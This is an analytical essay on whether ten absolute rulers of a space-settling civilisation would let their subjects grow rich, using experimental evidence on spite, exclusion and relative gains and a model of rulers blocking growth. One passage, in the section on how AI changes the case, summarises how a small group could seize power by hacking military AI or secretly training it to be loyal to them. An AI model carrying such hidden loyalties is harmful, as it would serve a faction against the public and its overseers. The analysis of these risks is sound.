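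Whether a ruler is protecting his rank or acting from spite can greatly change how he divides the stars. A ruler with 10¹⁹ stars who objects only to people drawing level with him can let each subject have a million. A spiteful ruler might refuse to share even what he doesn't need and cannot use, which is almost the whole cosmic endowment.

Rawls assumes that envy comes mainly from doubting one's own worth and feeling powerless to change this. People who are sure of their worth don't want to make themselves worse off to drag others down, and they don't jealously guard their own good fortune. He adds that people may start to guard their position jealously when they realise that others envy them, because they fear what the envious might do. He therefore expects that removing the causes of envy among the worse-off in a society would probably remove the causes of spite among the better-off too.

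A society run by ten people would have trouble meeting this condition. Rawls thinks envy is likely to turn hostile when people lack confidence in their own value, when daily life often reminds them painfully of how much less they have, and when they see no constructive alternative to opposing those above them. All three might be true of people with no useful work and no political voice. Rulers who responded by suppressing these people further would give them more reason for hostility.

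Making the subjects rich might help, but Rawls's solution relies on equal rights and mutual respect between citizens, which absolute rulers would not provide. His account of where spite comes from is also a hypothesis. A ruler might be entirely confident in his worth and still enjoy having a trillion times as much as everyone else.

Rawls discusses another possible cause of envy, the belief that total wealth is more or less fixed, so one family's gain must be another's loss. Some people think this belief makes envy common in poor peasant societies. A ruler who came to power in a world of scarcity might begrudge his subjects' gains for the same reason, and might relax after watching everyone get richer for a few decades. But the belief would become true again once every reachable star had an owner.

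### Keeping one good for the few

A ruler who wants to be one of the only people with a thousand-year lifespan or an enhanced mind must deny that good to everyone else, but he can let them have any other good.

*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) models a similar desire, in which people value an object partly for its own sake and partly because someone else wants it more and cannot have it. Suppose a treatment is worth 10 to a ruler for its own sake and 30 to the subject who wants it most. If the ruler gets extra pleasure equal to half the difference while the subject goes without, the treatment is worth 20 to him. Once the subject has it too, it is worth only 10, so the ruler would pay up to 10 to keep the subject from getting it.

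Imas and Madarász tested the idea by asking people how much they would pay for a custom-made T-shirt. When they publicly announced that they would bar some randomly chosen members of the group from buying one, the remaining people offered nearly 50% more. In auctions for the shirt, they barred two people from a group of six, and the four who could still bid offered nearly 60% more on average than bidders in groups of six with nobody barred, even though they had less competition. This effect largely disappeared when the bidders knew that the excluded people wanted the shirt less than they did. So the bidders seem to have valued the shirt more because other people wanted it and could not have it.

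A T-shirt is very different from a longer life, and the participants did not choose to bar anyone. But if rulers have the same kind of desire, it affects which goods they would keep for themselves. A title or a rare stone would be harmless to reserve, but in this model it gives rulers no extra pleasure unless other people want it more than the rulers do. Almost everyone wants to live longer, including people who already have plenty of everything else, so a longer life would be particularly tempting to withhold, and withholding it would do particular harm.

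Subjects might also be unable to buy what they are excluded from. Suppose a ruler owns the only island of its kind, which is worth 10 to him for its own sake and 30 to a subject. Normally, both would gain from a sale at any price between 10 and 30. But if the ruler also gets pleasure from excluding the subject, and that pleasure is worth half the difference between their valuations, he will not sell for less than 20. If it is worth the whole difference, he will not sell for less than 30, so no price would benefit both of them.

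The number of people a ruler must exclude is less clear. In the simplest version of the model, his pleasure depends only on the excluded person who wants the good most, so he could give long lives to everyone except one person. Imas and Madarász chose this version for simplicity. They also consider one in which his pleasure depends on the average unmet desire, so he loses a little pleasure with each person he admits.

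In another of their experiments, people offered more for an art print when more members of their group might be barred from buying it. This fits the averaging version but does not rule out the simple one, because barring more people makes it more likely that at least one of them badly wants the print.

Whether subjects can have "anything else" depends on how many goods the ruler feels this way about. The model doesn't include a wish to have more money than others, but it adds up the pleasure from exclusion over every kind of good. A ruler who took this pleasure in homes, travel and medicine would make his subjects poor by denying them each of these goods. Imas and Madarász don't claim that the desire applies equally to all goods, and they leave what strengthens or weakens it to later research. They also assume a narrow reference group, so a ruler might enjoy having something that the other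 nine lack and not care whether a subject has it.

### Whether such desires are rare or level off

Someone who thinks rulers can keep their rank while everyone else becomes rich can accept all of this and reply that few people want an ever larger lead or enjoy excluding others. *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, by Charness and Rabin, reports experiments in which people chose how to divide money. Participants cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, than about reducing differences. This is evidence that most people don't want others to have less.

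With only ten rulers, though, a rare desire may still matter. If one person in a hundred were spiteful and the ten were a random sample, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one was spiteful. If one person in ten were spiteful, the chance would be 65%. The true chance may be higher, because people who care most about rank probably try hardest to get to the top.

The harm a single spiteful ruler could do depends on how the ten rulers divide power. If each governs a tenth of the population, he can impoverish only his own tenth, but if each can veto settling space, he can keep everyone on Earth.

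The other reply is that even a ruler who always wants a larger lead may care less about each addition to it, as in the last column of the table. Researchers could test this by letting people pay to reduce someone else's earnings and varying how far ahead the payers already were. If people with larger leads would pay only when each dollar destroyed more of the other person's earnings, that would suggest that the desire levels off. If they would accept less destruction per dollar, abundance would be more dangerous.

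Researchers could tell ratio-maximisers from gap-maximisers by offering people changes like the joint project above, which widens the gap but lowers the ratio. They could learn about exclusion by making the excluded people richer in every other way and seeing whether participants became more willing to let them have the reserved good.

Laboratory experiments with small sums may reveal little about someone who owns galaxies, so the behaviour of real ruling groups is also useful evidence. The most informative cases are those where people below could have gained without making those above poorer. If rulers blocked such gains even when their power was secure, that would support the view that rank requires others to be poor. If they blocked only gains that threatened their power, that would suggest they cared more about authority than about anyone else's wealth.

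## The case that others can be rich but not powerful

Some rulers may care more about having final authority than about owning the most stars. Such a ruler must keep his subjects from overruling or removing him, but they can live in palaces without lowering his rank. He also has a reason to keep at least some of them alive, since he needs people to rule.

### Why authority is harder to share than wealth

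A person has final authority if he can settle a dispute and nobody else can overturn his decision. If a ruler gives away half of his stars, he still has the other half, and growth may replace what he gave. But if he lets an elected council overturn his decisions, the council has final authority, even if he still gets his way most of the time, and growth will not give that authority back to him.

People can divide authority in some ways. Ten rulers could each govern a tenth of the population, each with final authority in his own territory. Or they could decide everything by majority vote, which gives final authority to the group but to no single member. A ruler can also let his subjects decide where to live, whom to marry and what to believe. He keeps final authority as long as he can take these freedoms back, so his subjects may have a lot of day-to-day freedom but no guarantee of keeping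 it.

Many people might not mind leaving government to someone else. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of having no power at all. If so, most people value control over their own life much more than any further power. But absolute rulers can take away even that control, and people who fight their way to absolute rule probably want power more than most.

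The subjects could try to buy power from their rulers. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains that even a very generous offer might fail because a ruler who has given up power cannot make the new government keep paying him. And if he wants only to rule, no payment would make up for losing power.

### Which kinds of wealth turn into power

A ruler who wants to keep his authority has to worry about what his subjects own as well as how much. A good threatens him if they can use it to fight him, escape him or organise against him, or if they can trade it for something that would help them do so.

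| What subjects might own | How it could threaten the ruler | What he could offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | They could fight his police | Protection by his police |
| Computing power | They could run AI hackers, strategists and weapons designers | AI services on computers he controls |
| Spacecraft | They could settle where he can't reach them | Travel on his ships |
| Large organisations | Millions of people could act at the same moment | Choirs and sports clubs |
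| Independent media | They could learn what he is doing and who else objects | Entertainment |
| Housing | Hardly at all, unless they can sell it and buy weapons | Homes they can live in but not sell |
| Healthcare and long life | Hardly at all | Nearly all of it |

Subjects could therefore be extremely rich in homes, health and entertainment while their rulers barred them from everything else. The rulers would not need to limit their subjects' incomes if they could control what their subjects bought. A billionaire who can't buy a weapon, a large computer or a spacecraft is not much more dangerous than a pensioner with the same restrictions, though the billionaire could pay other people to help him.

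Some goods are harder to classify. Acemoglu and Robinson note that education makes people more productive but may also make it easier for them to organise against a ruler. An AI adviser that can plan complicated medical treatment could probably plan a protest too. A ruler might respond by offering advisers that help with everything except opposing him. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours raises the related worry that, as people come to depend on AI advice to make sense of the world, the advice may be subtly biased in favour of the companies that built the systems.

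Stars are among the most dangerous things a ruler could give away. In the earlier calculation, each subject got 1.25 million stars if the rulers kept 99.99% of the larger estimate. That is far more than anyone needs to live comfortably, and it is enough energy and material to build an enormous army. Distance would also make a rebellion harder to put down. Even the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so news of a rebellion there would take over four years to reach a ruler on Earth, and his orders would take as long to get back.

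The ruler could station his own machines around every star, or he could keep the stars and give his subjects some of what the stars produce. A subject who received a vast home and thousands of years of medical care would be far richer than anyone alive today, even if she owned no stars.

A ruler might also gain more control over people by steadily supplying them with goods instead of giving them property. If his machines maintain a woman's house and treat her illnesses, he can threaten to withdraw them when she disobeys, and the better her life is, the more she has to lose. A woman who owns the machines herself is much harder to threaten. So a ruler who uses dependence to control people wouldn't object to their living comfortably, as long as they couldn't provide for themselves.

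### What states do about each other's gains

International relations scholars have argued about a similar problem, in which two states can both gain from a trade deal but one may refuse because the other would gain more. Liberal institutionalists thought that international institutions could often help states cooperate even though no world government enforces their agreements. Joseph Grieco, a realist, replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that they had misunderstood how the lack of a world government discourages cooperation. Realists think a state has to worry that its partner will gain more and later use the advantage against it. Grieco represented this worry with a number for how sensitive a state is to gaps in payoffs, which corresponds to *b* in the earlier formula for a ruler who enjoys being ahead.

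But a state can worry about gaps without caring about rank. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes this worry to the constraints states face, whereas earlier work usually attributed it to their preferences. In his model, relative gains block cooperation when a state can use its advantage to attack. If the losses from war would be small enough to make fighting worthwhile, a state that gains less today may face an attack from a stronger partner tomorrow. The same two states can cooperate if the losses would be too large for either to attack.

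In a simplified example, two countries each have 100, and a trade deal would give the first 10 more and the second 30 more. If neither can profitably attack the other, the first country accepts, because it prefers 110 to 100. But suppose the second country's lead would give it a 15% chance of conquering the first and taking everything. The first country can then expect only 85% of 110, or 93.5, so it refuses the deal, even though it still cares only about its own wealth.

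A ruler who stops his subjects from getting rich may fear what they would do with the money, rather than want them to be poor. If he allowed better healthcare but banned private spacecraft, fear would be the more likely explanation.

Duncan Snidal found in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but matters much less when there are more than two. Suppose two rulers make a deal that brings one of them 6 and the other 4. If they are the only rulers, the second loses 2 relative to the first. If there are ten, he also gains 4 relative to each of the eight outside the deal, and may well think the deal worthwhile.

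A ruler with 8 billion subjects has a reason to worry more about organisations than about private fortunes. Any one subject getting rich might seem even less of a threat among so many, but if they can act together, he faces a single opponent with all of their resources.

A 2024 blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, recommends Powell's work and distinguishes how a good is divided from the benefits that follow an agreement. In 1993, for example, China and India reaffirmed a position on their disputed border that China had largely imposed. The post argues that any goodwill afterwards was an added benefit, and that India still got less than it wanted. Authority is like the disputed land, because only one side can hold any given part of it. A ruler could let his subjects benefit enormously while keeping all his authority.

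### When rulers block growth

Some governments resist technologies and reforms that would make their countries richer, even though a richer country can pay more tax. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that powerful groups block growth mainly when they fear it will cost them their power. A group with secure political power, they argue, could let the economy grow and then take some of the gains for itself. They were responding to other economists, who had blamed groups such as monopolists for resisting new technologies that threaten their profits.

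Growth could threaten a ruler's power by making his rivals richer, since they can spend their new wealth on contesting it. It could also cause unrest where he doesn't expect it, or create conditions he is less suited to handle than those in which he rose to power.

In each period of their model, a ruler decides whether to allow a new technology that costs nothing and multiplies output by *α*. The citizens then learn the cost of replacing him and decide whether to do it. He takes a fixed share of output in tax while he rules and gets nothing after he loses power. Any new ruler introduces the technology immediately.

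The cost of replacing the ruler, as a fraction of output, averages *μ* if he has allowed the technology and *γμ* if he has blocked it. A high *μ* means he is hard to remove. The number *γ* is at least 1, and the higher it is, the more growth weakens his position. The actual cost can be up to ½ above or below the average. It can be negative, for example if the ruler is so incompetent that the country is better off without him.

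If he has allowed the technology, the citizens remove him only when the cost is negative, so his chance of keeping power is ½ + *μ*. If he has blocked it, removing him also brings them the technology, which adds *α* − 1 to output. They keep him only if the cost of removing him is at least that high, which has a probability of ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1). (If either formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the probability is 0 or 1.) Growth multiplies his revenue by *α*, so he allows it if

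*α*(½ + *μ*) ≥ ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1)

The table shows what happens if the technology raises output by 10% (*α* = 1.1) and the ruler is three times as hard to remove, on average, when he blocks it (*γ* = 3). The last column is for a ruler who doesn't care about revenue and picks the option that gives him the better chance of keeping power.

| How hard he is to remove (*μ*) | Chance of keeping power if he allows growth | Chance if he blocks it | Ruler who wants revenue | Ruler who wants only to rule |
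|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | Allows it | Allows it |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| 0.45 | 95% | 100% | Allows it | Blocks it |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Allows it | Doesn't mind |

A ruler who faces strong competition allows growth because his citizens will probably throw him out if he doesn't. A completely secure ruler can allow it because nobody can remove him either way. A ruler in between may block growth because he is safe only as long as nothing changes. With these numbers, a ruler who wants revenue blocks growth when *μ* is between about 0.08 and 0.41. A ruler who wants only to rule keeps blocking it until he is completely secure.

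Acemoglu and Robinson consider benefits of office that don't grow with the economy, some of which may have nothing to do with money. The larger these benefits are, the more likely a ruler is to block growth. In their model a country can eventually escape this problem, because whenever citizens replace a ruler, the new one introduces the technology. Output rises over time until the extra tax revenue is worth the risk of losing office, even to rulers who greatly enjoy holding it. But this depends on rulers wanting revenue, and if every ruler cared only about his rank, no level of output would make that risk worth taking.

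The model shows why blocking growth could make sense for a ruler, but not how often rulers do it. Acemoglu and Robinson support the model with nineteenth-century cases, including governments that distrusted railways, but they call their interpretation of these cases speculative.

### How much risk a ruler will accept

Suppose a ruler values his position at 100 and would gain 5 from growth. If growth adds 10 percentage points to his risk of losing power, his expected loss is 10, so he blocks growth. If it adds only 1 point, his expected loss is 1, so he allows it. At 5 points, his expected loss equals his gain.

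A ruler who cares only about rank gains nothing from growth itself, so he would block it if it added any risk, but want it if it made him even slightly safer.

Even a small risk could outweigh the slight generosity that Bostrom and colleagues hope for. If a ruler values his subjects becoming rich at 0.001, he will accept an added risk of at most 1 in 100,000. Growth makes generosity cheaper, but it doesn't necessarily make rich subjects less risky.

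Longer lives could make rulers more cautious. If having rich subjects adds 0.1 percentage points to a ruler's yearly risk of losing power, he may barely notice it over a ten-year reign. Over a thousand years, that added risk alone amounts to a 63% chance of losing power. A ruler who expects to live that long also has far more years in office to lose.

Foreign threats can give rulers a reason to allow growth. Acemoglu and Robinson find that a ruler is less likely to block growth if a more advanced country might invade, because a richer economy is easier to defend. Suppose growth would cut his chance of surviving challenges at home from 100% to 85%, but raise his chance of avoiding conquest from 75% to 90%. His overall chance of keeping power would rise from 75% to 76.5%. Even a ruler who cared only about rank would allow growth in this case.

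Rivalry among the ten rulers might help their subjects if richer subjects made a ruler's territory stronger. But if machines did all the work and fighting, a ruler could strengthen his territory without making anyone else richer.

### How AI changes the case

Rulers today depend on police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may join it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime last without support from the public or wider elites. Machines could also reduce the risk that comes with growth.

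In one of the mechanisms that Acemoglu and Robinson describe, a major economic change makes a ruler easier to overthrow because he no longer knows where the next uprising will start. Before the change, he knows which regions are rebellious and concentrates his troops there. Afterward, he has to spread them out. Suppose he has 10,000 soldiers and two of his ten regions are dangerous. Before the change, he can send 5,000 to each dangerous region. Afterward, two regions are still dangerous but he can't tell which, so he sends 1,000 to each of the ten. If an uprising has a 1% chance of succeeding against 5,000 soldiers and a 10% chance against 1,000, his risk of losing power rises from about 2% to 19%.

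If he had 100,000 robot soldiers instead, he could put 10,000 in every region, and his risk would stay below 2% even after the change. He could then let the economy grow without worrying much about where unrest might start.

80,000 Hours makes a related argument about repression. Autocrats repress people partly to protect their power, so a ruler certain to stay in power forever would have no rational reason to torture dissidents or restrict free speech. He might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. 80,000 Hours thinks this argument is plausible enough to consider, but not particularly compelling.

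AI could also create new dangers for rulers. 80,000 Hours describes how a small group could seize a country by hacking its military AI systems or secretly training them to be loyal to the group. Such a coup would need few or no human supporters. The ten rulers might then have more to fear from one another, and from the engineers who maintain their machines, than from 8 billion ordinary people. The rulers might prevent such a coup by keeping those people away from advanced computers, but not by keeping them poor.

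80,000 Hours notes that governments now have economic reasons to look after people, because happier and healthier workers produce more and pay more tax. These workers are also less likely to rebel. If automated labour led to AI companies providing nearly all of a government's revenue, those economic reasons would disappear.

This also changes what the Acemoglu–Robinson model implies. In that model, a secure ruler allows growth because he can tax it, and his citizens get richer because they produce it. Once machines produce everything, he can have growth without his citizens getting richer. In the earlier example, he would still gain 5 from a larger economy but 0 from sharing it with his subjects. So even a ruler who loves money would treat his subjects' wealth much as a ruler who cares only about rank does, and any added risk would be enough to make him withhold it.

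Automation would also weaken the subjects' means of resistance. Strikes don't work if nobody needs the strikers, and 80,000 Hours expects uprisings to fail if machines do all the fighting. Rulers would then have less reason to fear rich subjects, but subjects couldn't demand to become rich. If a single regime ruled the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies, and so would lose another reason to want a prosperous population.

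The order of these changes could matter a great deal. If machines replace workers before machines can protect rulers, the rulers will face billions of people who bring in no revenue but can still overthrow them. They might ban private spacecraft and powerful computers, and hand out homes and healthcare to keep people calm, much as the Gulf monarchies have spent oil money on their citizens. If the rulers later became completely secure, they could safely lift the bans, but also stop the handouts.

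Slight goodwill or spite could sway a completely secure ruler who cares only about authority, just as it could sway the indifferent ruler described earlier. 80,000 Hours thinks most people could live better than the very richest do today, but only if the powerful chose to allow it. Even if such a ruler shared, his subjects could not make him continue.

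## What experiments and surveys show about the form of the desire

If weak preferences can sway a secure ruler, it matters which ones people tend to have. Some people hate having less than others, and some want a larger lead when they are already ahead. Both may turn down money for the sake of their position, so a survey can easily mistake one for the other. But a ruler who owns most of a galaxy has more than any of his subjects whatever happens, so he has a reason to mind their getting richer only if he cares about the size of his lead or wants them to be poor for its own sake.

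### Disliking being behind

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, you earn $50,000 a year and other people earn $25,000. In the other, you earn $100,000 and other people earn $200,000. About half of the respondents chose the first world, giving up half of their possible income to earn more than others, though the choice was hypothetical and no real money was at stake.

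The survey is also weaker evidence about rulers than it seems. Someone who moves from the first world to the second goes from earning twice as much as others to earning half as much. His rank, the ratio of his income to theirs and his dollar lead over them all fall at once, so his answer can't show which of them he cared about. A ruler's choice would be more like one between earning $200,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $210,000 while others earn $150,000. He comes first in both worlds, but his lead is much smaller in the second. Someone who picked $50,000 in the original survey might still take the $210,000.

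Solnick returned to the subject about ten years later. The University of Vermont, where she taught, summarized her new findings by suggesting that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses". If so, many people have a threshold desire that a small lead would satisfy, and a ruler like them could leave almost everything to his subjects.

People also care about position more in some things than in others. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes results from two of Solnick and Hemenway's surveys. In the 1998 survey, physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the things in which people most wanted to outdo others, and they cared least about outdoing others in vacation time. In the 2005 survey, health and safety were among the things in which people cared least about position. This slightly eases the worry that rulers would keep long lives for themselves, but does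 less to ease the worry that they would keep enhanced minds for themselves. The 2005 survey found no significant effect of income on the answers, but its respondents were not oligarchs, who might answer differently.

Surveys of life satisfaction can also reveal concern with rank. Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), in *Money and Happiness*, used seven years of a survey of about 12,000 British adults, who rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. For each person, they calculated the fraction of the other people in the sample who had a lower household income, so someone richer than 75 out of 100 others scored 0.75. After adjusting for age, health, employment and other factors, they found that the person at the top was about 0.29 standard deviations more satisfied than the person at the bottom. Once they took rank into account, income itself made no further difference. Rank also predicted satisfaction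 better than income did when they ranked each person only against others from the same region, of the same age, or of the same sex and education.

Rank, however, predicted satisfaction only slightly better than income did. Rank and the control variables together explained 8.38% of the variation in satisfaction, while income and the same controls explained 8.26%. In comparisons of the same people from year to year, the estimated effect of rank fell to about a fifth of its earlier size, though rank was still a stronger predictor than income.

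Boyce and colleagues also found that their model fitted best when each richer person counted 1.75 times as much as each poorer one, so people seem to compare themselves more with those above them than with those below. A ruler with nobody above him gets the highest possible score in their formula, and he keeps it however rich his subjects become, as long as none overtakes him. But the formula ignores how far apart people are, so it can't show whether a rich man wants to be further ahead. And people who are unhappy about being outranked may not be willing to do anything about it.

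### Paying to burn other people's money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) tested whether people would act on such feelings when it cost them real money. They recruited 116 people at Warwick University, mostly students, and put them in groups of four. The players won money by betting on random draws. Two players in each group also received extra money because their surnames came first alphabetically. These two had about £11 each on average, and the other two about £6. Everyone could then anonymously "burn" the others' money by paying between 2p and 25p for each pound destroyed.

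In one experiment, 62.5% of players paid to burn some of other players' money, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. Raising the price of burning had no clear effect on whether people did it at all. Players who faced the highest price spent an average of about 15% of their own earnings on burning.

Most burners aimed mainly at the richest players, and the poorer players were especially keen to destroy money that others had received as a gift. This looks like resentment at being unfairly behind. In *Egalitarian motives in humans*, Dawes, Fowler and colleagues found something similar in a game with no cooperation to reward or encourage. Their participants paid to reduce some people's incomes but also to increase other people's, which someone who only wanted others to have less would not do.

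The richer players in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment burned about as much as the poorer ones, which is harder to explain by resentment. Some of the richer players probably expected the others to burn their money and wanted to retaliate in advance. One player, who had received a gift and won the most at betting, wrote of the others, "So I fried them first". Zizzo also ran a version in which the computer carried out the choices of only one randomly selected player, so nobody had to worry about what the others would do. The results were broadly similar, so fear was probably not the only motive.

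A ruler could have the same fear. If he became rich because he happened to own the right machines at the right moment, his subjects might see his fortune as undeserved. He might then act against them before they could act against him, even if he had never wanted them to be poor.

### Getting ahead of an equal

Some people will pay to get ahead of someone who has exactly as much as they do. In *Spite and Development* (2008), Fehr, Hoff and Kshetramade studied this in villages in Uttar Pradesh, a poor state in northern India, to learn whether a long history of extreme hierarchy affects how willing people are to harm one another.

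In one game, the first player could send 50 rupees, about a day's wage for an unskilled worker, to a second player. The experimenters tripled the money, and the second player then either shared everything equally or kept it all. If he shared, the two players and an onlooker each had 100 rupees. The onlooker could then pay to reduce the second player's money, and for every 2 rupees he paid, the second player lost 10. A purely selfish onlooker would pay nothing, and a second player who shared had done nothing wrong to be punished for.

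Yet between 61% and 73% of onlookers punished the man who had shared, depending on the three players' castes. By paying 2 rupees, an onlooker went from level with him to ahead by 98 to 90. Many of the 205 onlookers were frank about their reasons. One said "I want to defeat B", as the experimenters called the second player, and another said he was jealous. Everyone who played had first passed a test of the rules, so confusion is unlikely to explain such a high rate.

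Fehr and colleagues also report simpler choices, in which people divided money between themselves and an anonymous person of similar caste from their own village. Between 30 and 45 people from each caste group faced each choice. The table shows four of them, with the chooser's own rupees first.

| Option chosen | Option rejected | Effect of the choice | High caste | Low caste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
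| 90 and 70 | 90 and 90 | Puts the chooser ahead at no cost | 42% | 21% |
| 150 and 100 | 160 and 160 | Puts the chooser ahead at a cost of 10 | 30% | 33% |
| 100 and 100 | 110 and 180 | Stops the chooser falling behind at a cost of 10 | 44% | 29% |
| 150 and 150 | 160 and 100 | Gives up a lead at a cost of 10 | 83% | 53% |

High-caste people were twice as likely to put themselves ahead when it was free, though with 38 people in each group the difference was barely statistically significant. When getting ahead cost 10 rupees, about a third of each group still did it, and the difference disappeared.

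In the last row, by contrast, high-caste people were much more likely than low-caste people to give up both a lead and 10 rupees so that the other person could have as much as they did. Across all the choices, Fehr and colleagues estimate that both groups valued the other person's gains when they were ahead, and that high-caste people put a clearly negative value on those gains only when they were behind. The most dominant people in this experiment therefore differed from the rest mainly in how much they hated being behind, which should matter little to someone nobody can overtake.

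In another game, two players earned 10 rupees each if both cooperated and 7 if neither did. If only one cooperated, he got 3 and the other got 7. After five rounds, both players were cooperating in 67% of low-caste pairs, compared with 19% of high-caste pairs. Fehr and colleagues suggest that high-caste men were more concerned about status. A later article in Ideas for India describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 122 men, and puts more weight on how culture affects people's interpretation of a loss when their partner fails to cooperate. A man who takes the loss as an insult may refuse to cooperate again even if he has no wish to be richer than his partner.

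None of the evidence so far tests the situation of a ruler, who is already ahead of everyone else. The onlookers started level with the man they punished, and in all seven choices that Fehr and colleagues list, at least one option left the chooser level or behind. A person might pay to get ahead of an equal and then not care how large the lead is.

### Widening an existing lead

A better test puts people ahead whatever they choose. Fehr and colleagues describe one by the psychologist Paul van Lange, who studied more than 2,000 people in the Netherlands. About 12% or 13% of them made choices such as taking 480 for themselves and leaving 80 for another person, rather than 540 and 280. They gave up 60 to widen their lead from 260 to 400.

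By the earlier formula for spite, a person makes this choice only if *b*, the weight he puts on the gap, is more than about 0.43, which is a strong preference. In the earlier example, a ruler with this *b* who cared about his average lead over his subjects would give up as many as 3,750 of his own stars to keep them on Earth. Nobody knows whether the desire to beat one stranger would scale up this far, but about one person in eight seems to have that desire.

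Another experiment gives a clue about whether such people want a larger gap or a larger ratio. Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher let people contribute to a common fund and then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Roughly 13% contributed nothing and then punished those who had contributed, but only when each dollar they paid took more than one dollar from the victim.

When the person who is ahead loses the same amount as the other person, the gap between them stays the same but the ratio rises. If he has $20 and the other has $10, and both lose $5, he goes from having twice as much to having three times as much. Someone who badly wanted a larger ratio should have kept punishing. Nobody did, which suggests that these people cared about the gap, although someone with a weaker desire for a larger ratio might have decided it wasn't worth the money. This is hopeful, because a ruler who wants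 the largest gap but will accept a slightly smaller one leaves his subjects with vastly more than a ruler who wants the largest ratio.

People can also want their group to be ahead of others. *Vladimir's Choice and the Distribution of Social Resources* (Sidanius, Haley and colleagues, 2007) is named after a fable in which God offers Vladimir, a poor peasant, anything he wants, on condition that his neighbour gets twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. In the study, 176 White students at the University of California, Los Angeles, divided an imaginary budget between mostly White and minority student organisations.

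| Millions for White organisations | Millions for minority organisations | Students choosing this |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | 11.4% |
| 17 | 21 | 6.8% |
| 15 | 17 | 10.2% |
| 13 | 13 | 55.7% |
| 11 | 9 | 6.8% |
| 9 | 5 | 4.5% |
| 7 | 1 | 4.5% |

Most students chose equality, although both groups would have received more if the White organisations had come second. About 16% gave up money for their own group so that it would come first. Of these 28 students, 12 chose the smallest lead, which would have been enough if they only wanted to win. Eight chose the largest lead, which gave their own group barely a third of what it could have had. The students were dividing imaginary money that belonged to someone else, so real sacrifices would probably be rarer.

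Students were more likely to choose a lead if they agreed with statements such as "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups", which psychologists use to measure social dominance orientation (a correlation of 0.31). They were also more likely to do so if they believed that one group's gain is another's loss (0.23). How strongly they identified with their own ethnic group made no significant difference.

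### Whether people lose interest in a larger lead

The most direct evidence on rulers' likely behaviour comes from an experiment that varied how far ahead people already were. Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen (2011) recruited 318 people at the University of Rennes in France for *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences* and let half of them reduce a partner's earnings. To destroy 50 of the partner's points, these deciders always had to give up 10 of their own. Eight points were worth one euro. In some tasks the decider had 50 points and the partner had up to 600, and in others these amounts were reversed. The experimenters paid out one randomly chosen task.

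The deciders destroyed their partner's points in about a quarter of all cases, and did so more often when they were ahead than when they were behind. Of those who faced both kinds of task, 26 destroyed points more often when ahead and 12 more often when behind. When deciders had a very large lead, a third or more chose to take away everything the partner had. Envy was not the main motive, although Abbink and colleagues and the people in the role of victim had expected it to be.

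Burning also tended to become more common as the lead grew. If a wider gap lost its appeal faster than extra wealth did, burning should have become rarer, so this result weakens the hope that a ruler who always wants a larger lead will lose interest in it as he gets richer. But a decider with 600 points was also richer than one with 70, so the 10-point price probably mattered less to him. The increase could therefore reflect more concern about the lead or less about the price. The leads were also small by a ruler's standards, at most 12 times what the partner had.

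The result also depended on how the experimenters put the question. They described the same outcomes to other participants as a chance to create money. A decider with 590 points, for example, could gain 10 and give 50 to a partner who had nothing. Turning this down has the same effect as starting with 600 and giving up 10 to burn the partner's 50. The overall rate of harm was again about a quarter, but now people did more harm when they were behind.

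So the same people might treat a poorer stranger quite differently depending on whether they see themselves as destroying wealth or allowing it. Abbink and colleagues suggest that the option to destroy makes people think competitively, whereas a chance to create wealth makes them think about cooperation. If rulers react similarly, their subjects would do well to present settling space as a joint project from which everyone gains. Relying on this would be risky, because a ruler who saw the same facts as a contest might decide the opposite.

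These studies suggest that disliking being behind is common. About half of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents gave up imaginary income to avoid it, and 29% to 44% of the Indian participants gave up real money. About one person in eight in the Dutch study showed a wish to widen a lead. In the French study, at least one in three did so at the largest leads when the experimenters talked of destruction. No single percentage describes human nature here, because the results change with the price, the setting and the wording.

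### People who would rather others had more

Most people in these experiments did not try to extend a lead, and many gave up money to help someone else. But Charness and Rabin found that people who were keen to raise everyone's payoffs became less willing to make sacrifices for a fair outcome when others refused to make any, and sometimes punished unfair behaviour. A ruler might therefore be generous until he decided that his subjects were ungrateful.

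Raymond Fisman and colleagues looked for such preferences among people likely to hold power. *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (2015) compared Yale Law School students with a broad sample of Americans. Participants divided money between themselves and someone else, and each dollar they gave up sometimes brought the other person more than a dollar and sometimes less.

The Yale students were less fair-minded, meaning they put more weight on their own payoffs relative to the other person's. They also cared much more about efficiency, so they responded more when they could help the other person a lot by giving up little. This combination could be better for a ruler's subjects than it sounds. A ruler with far more stars than he can use can enrich others at almost no loss to himself, and people who care about efficiency give most in that situation.

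However, this design can't distinguish selfishness from a desire for a larger lead. A participant who keeps all the money may want to spend it, or may enjoy the other person getting nothing. Abbink and colleagues make the same criticism of experiments in which the most harmful option is keeping everything. Experiments can reveal spite only if participants can pay to do more harm than that.

### Whether rulers would resemble the participants

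The people in these studies were mostly students and villagers. Even if they are typical of humanity, rulers may not be.

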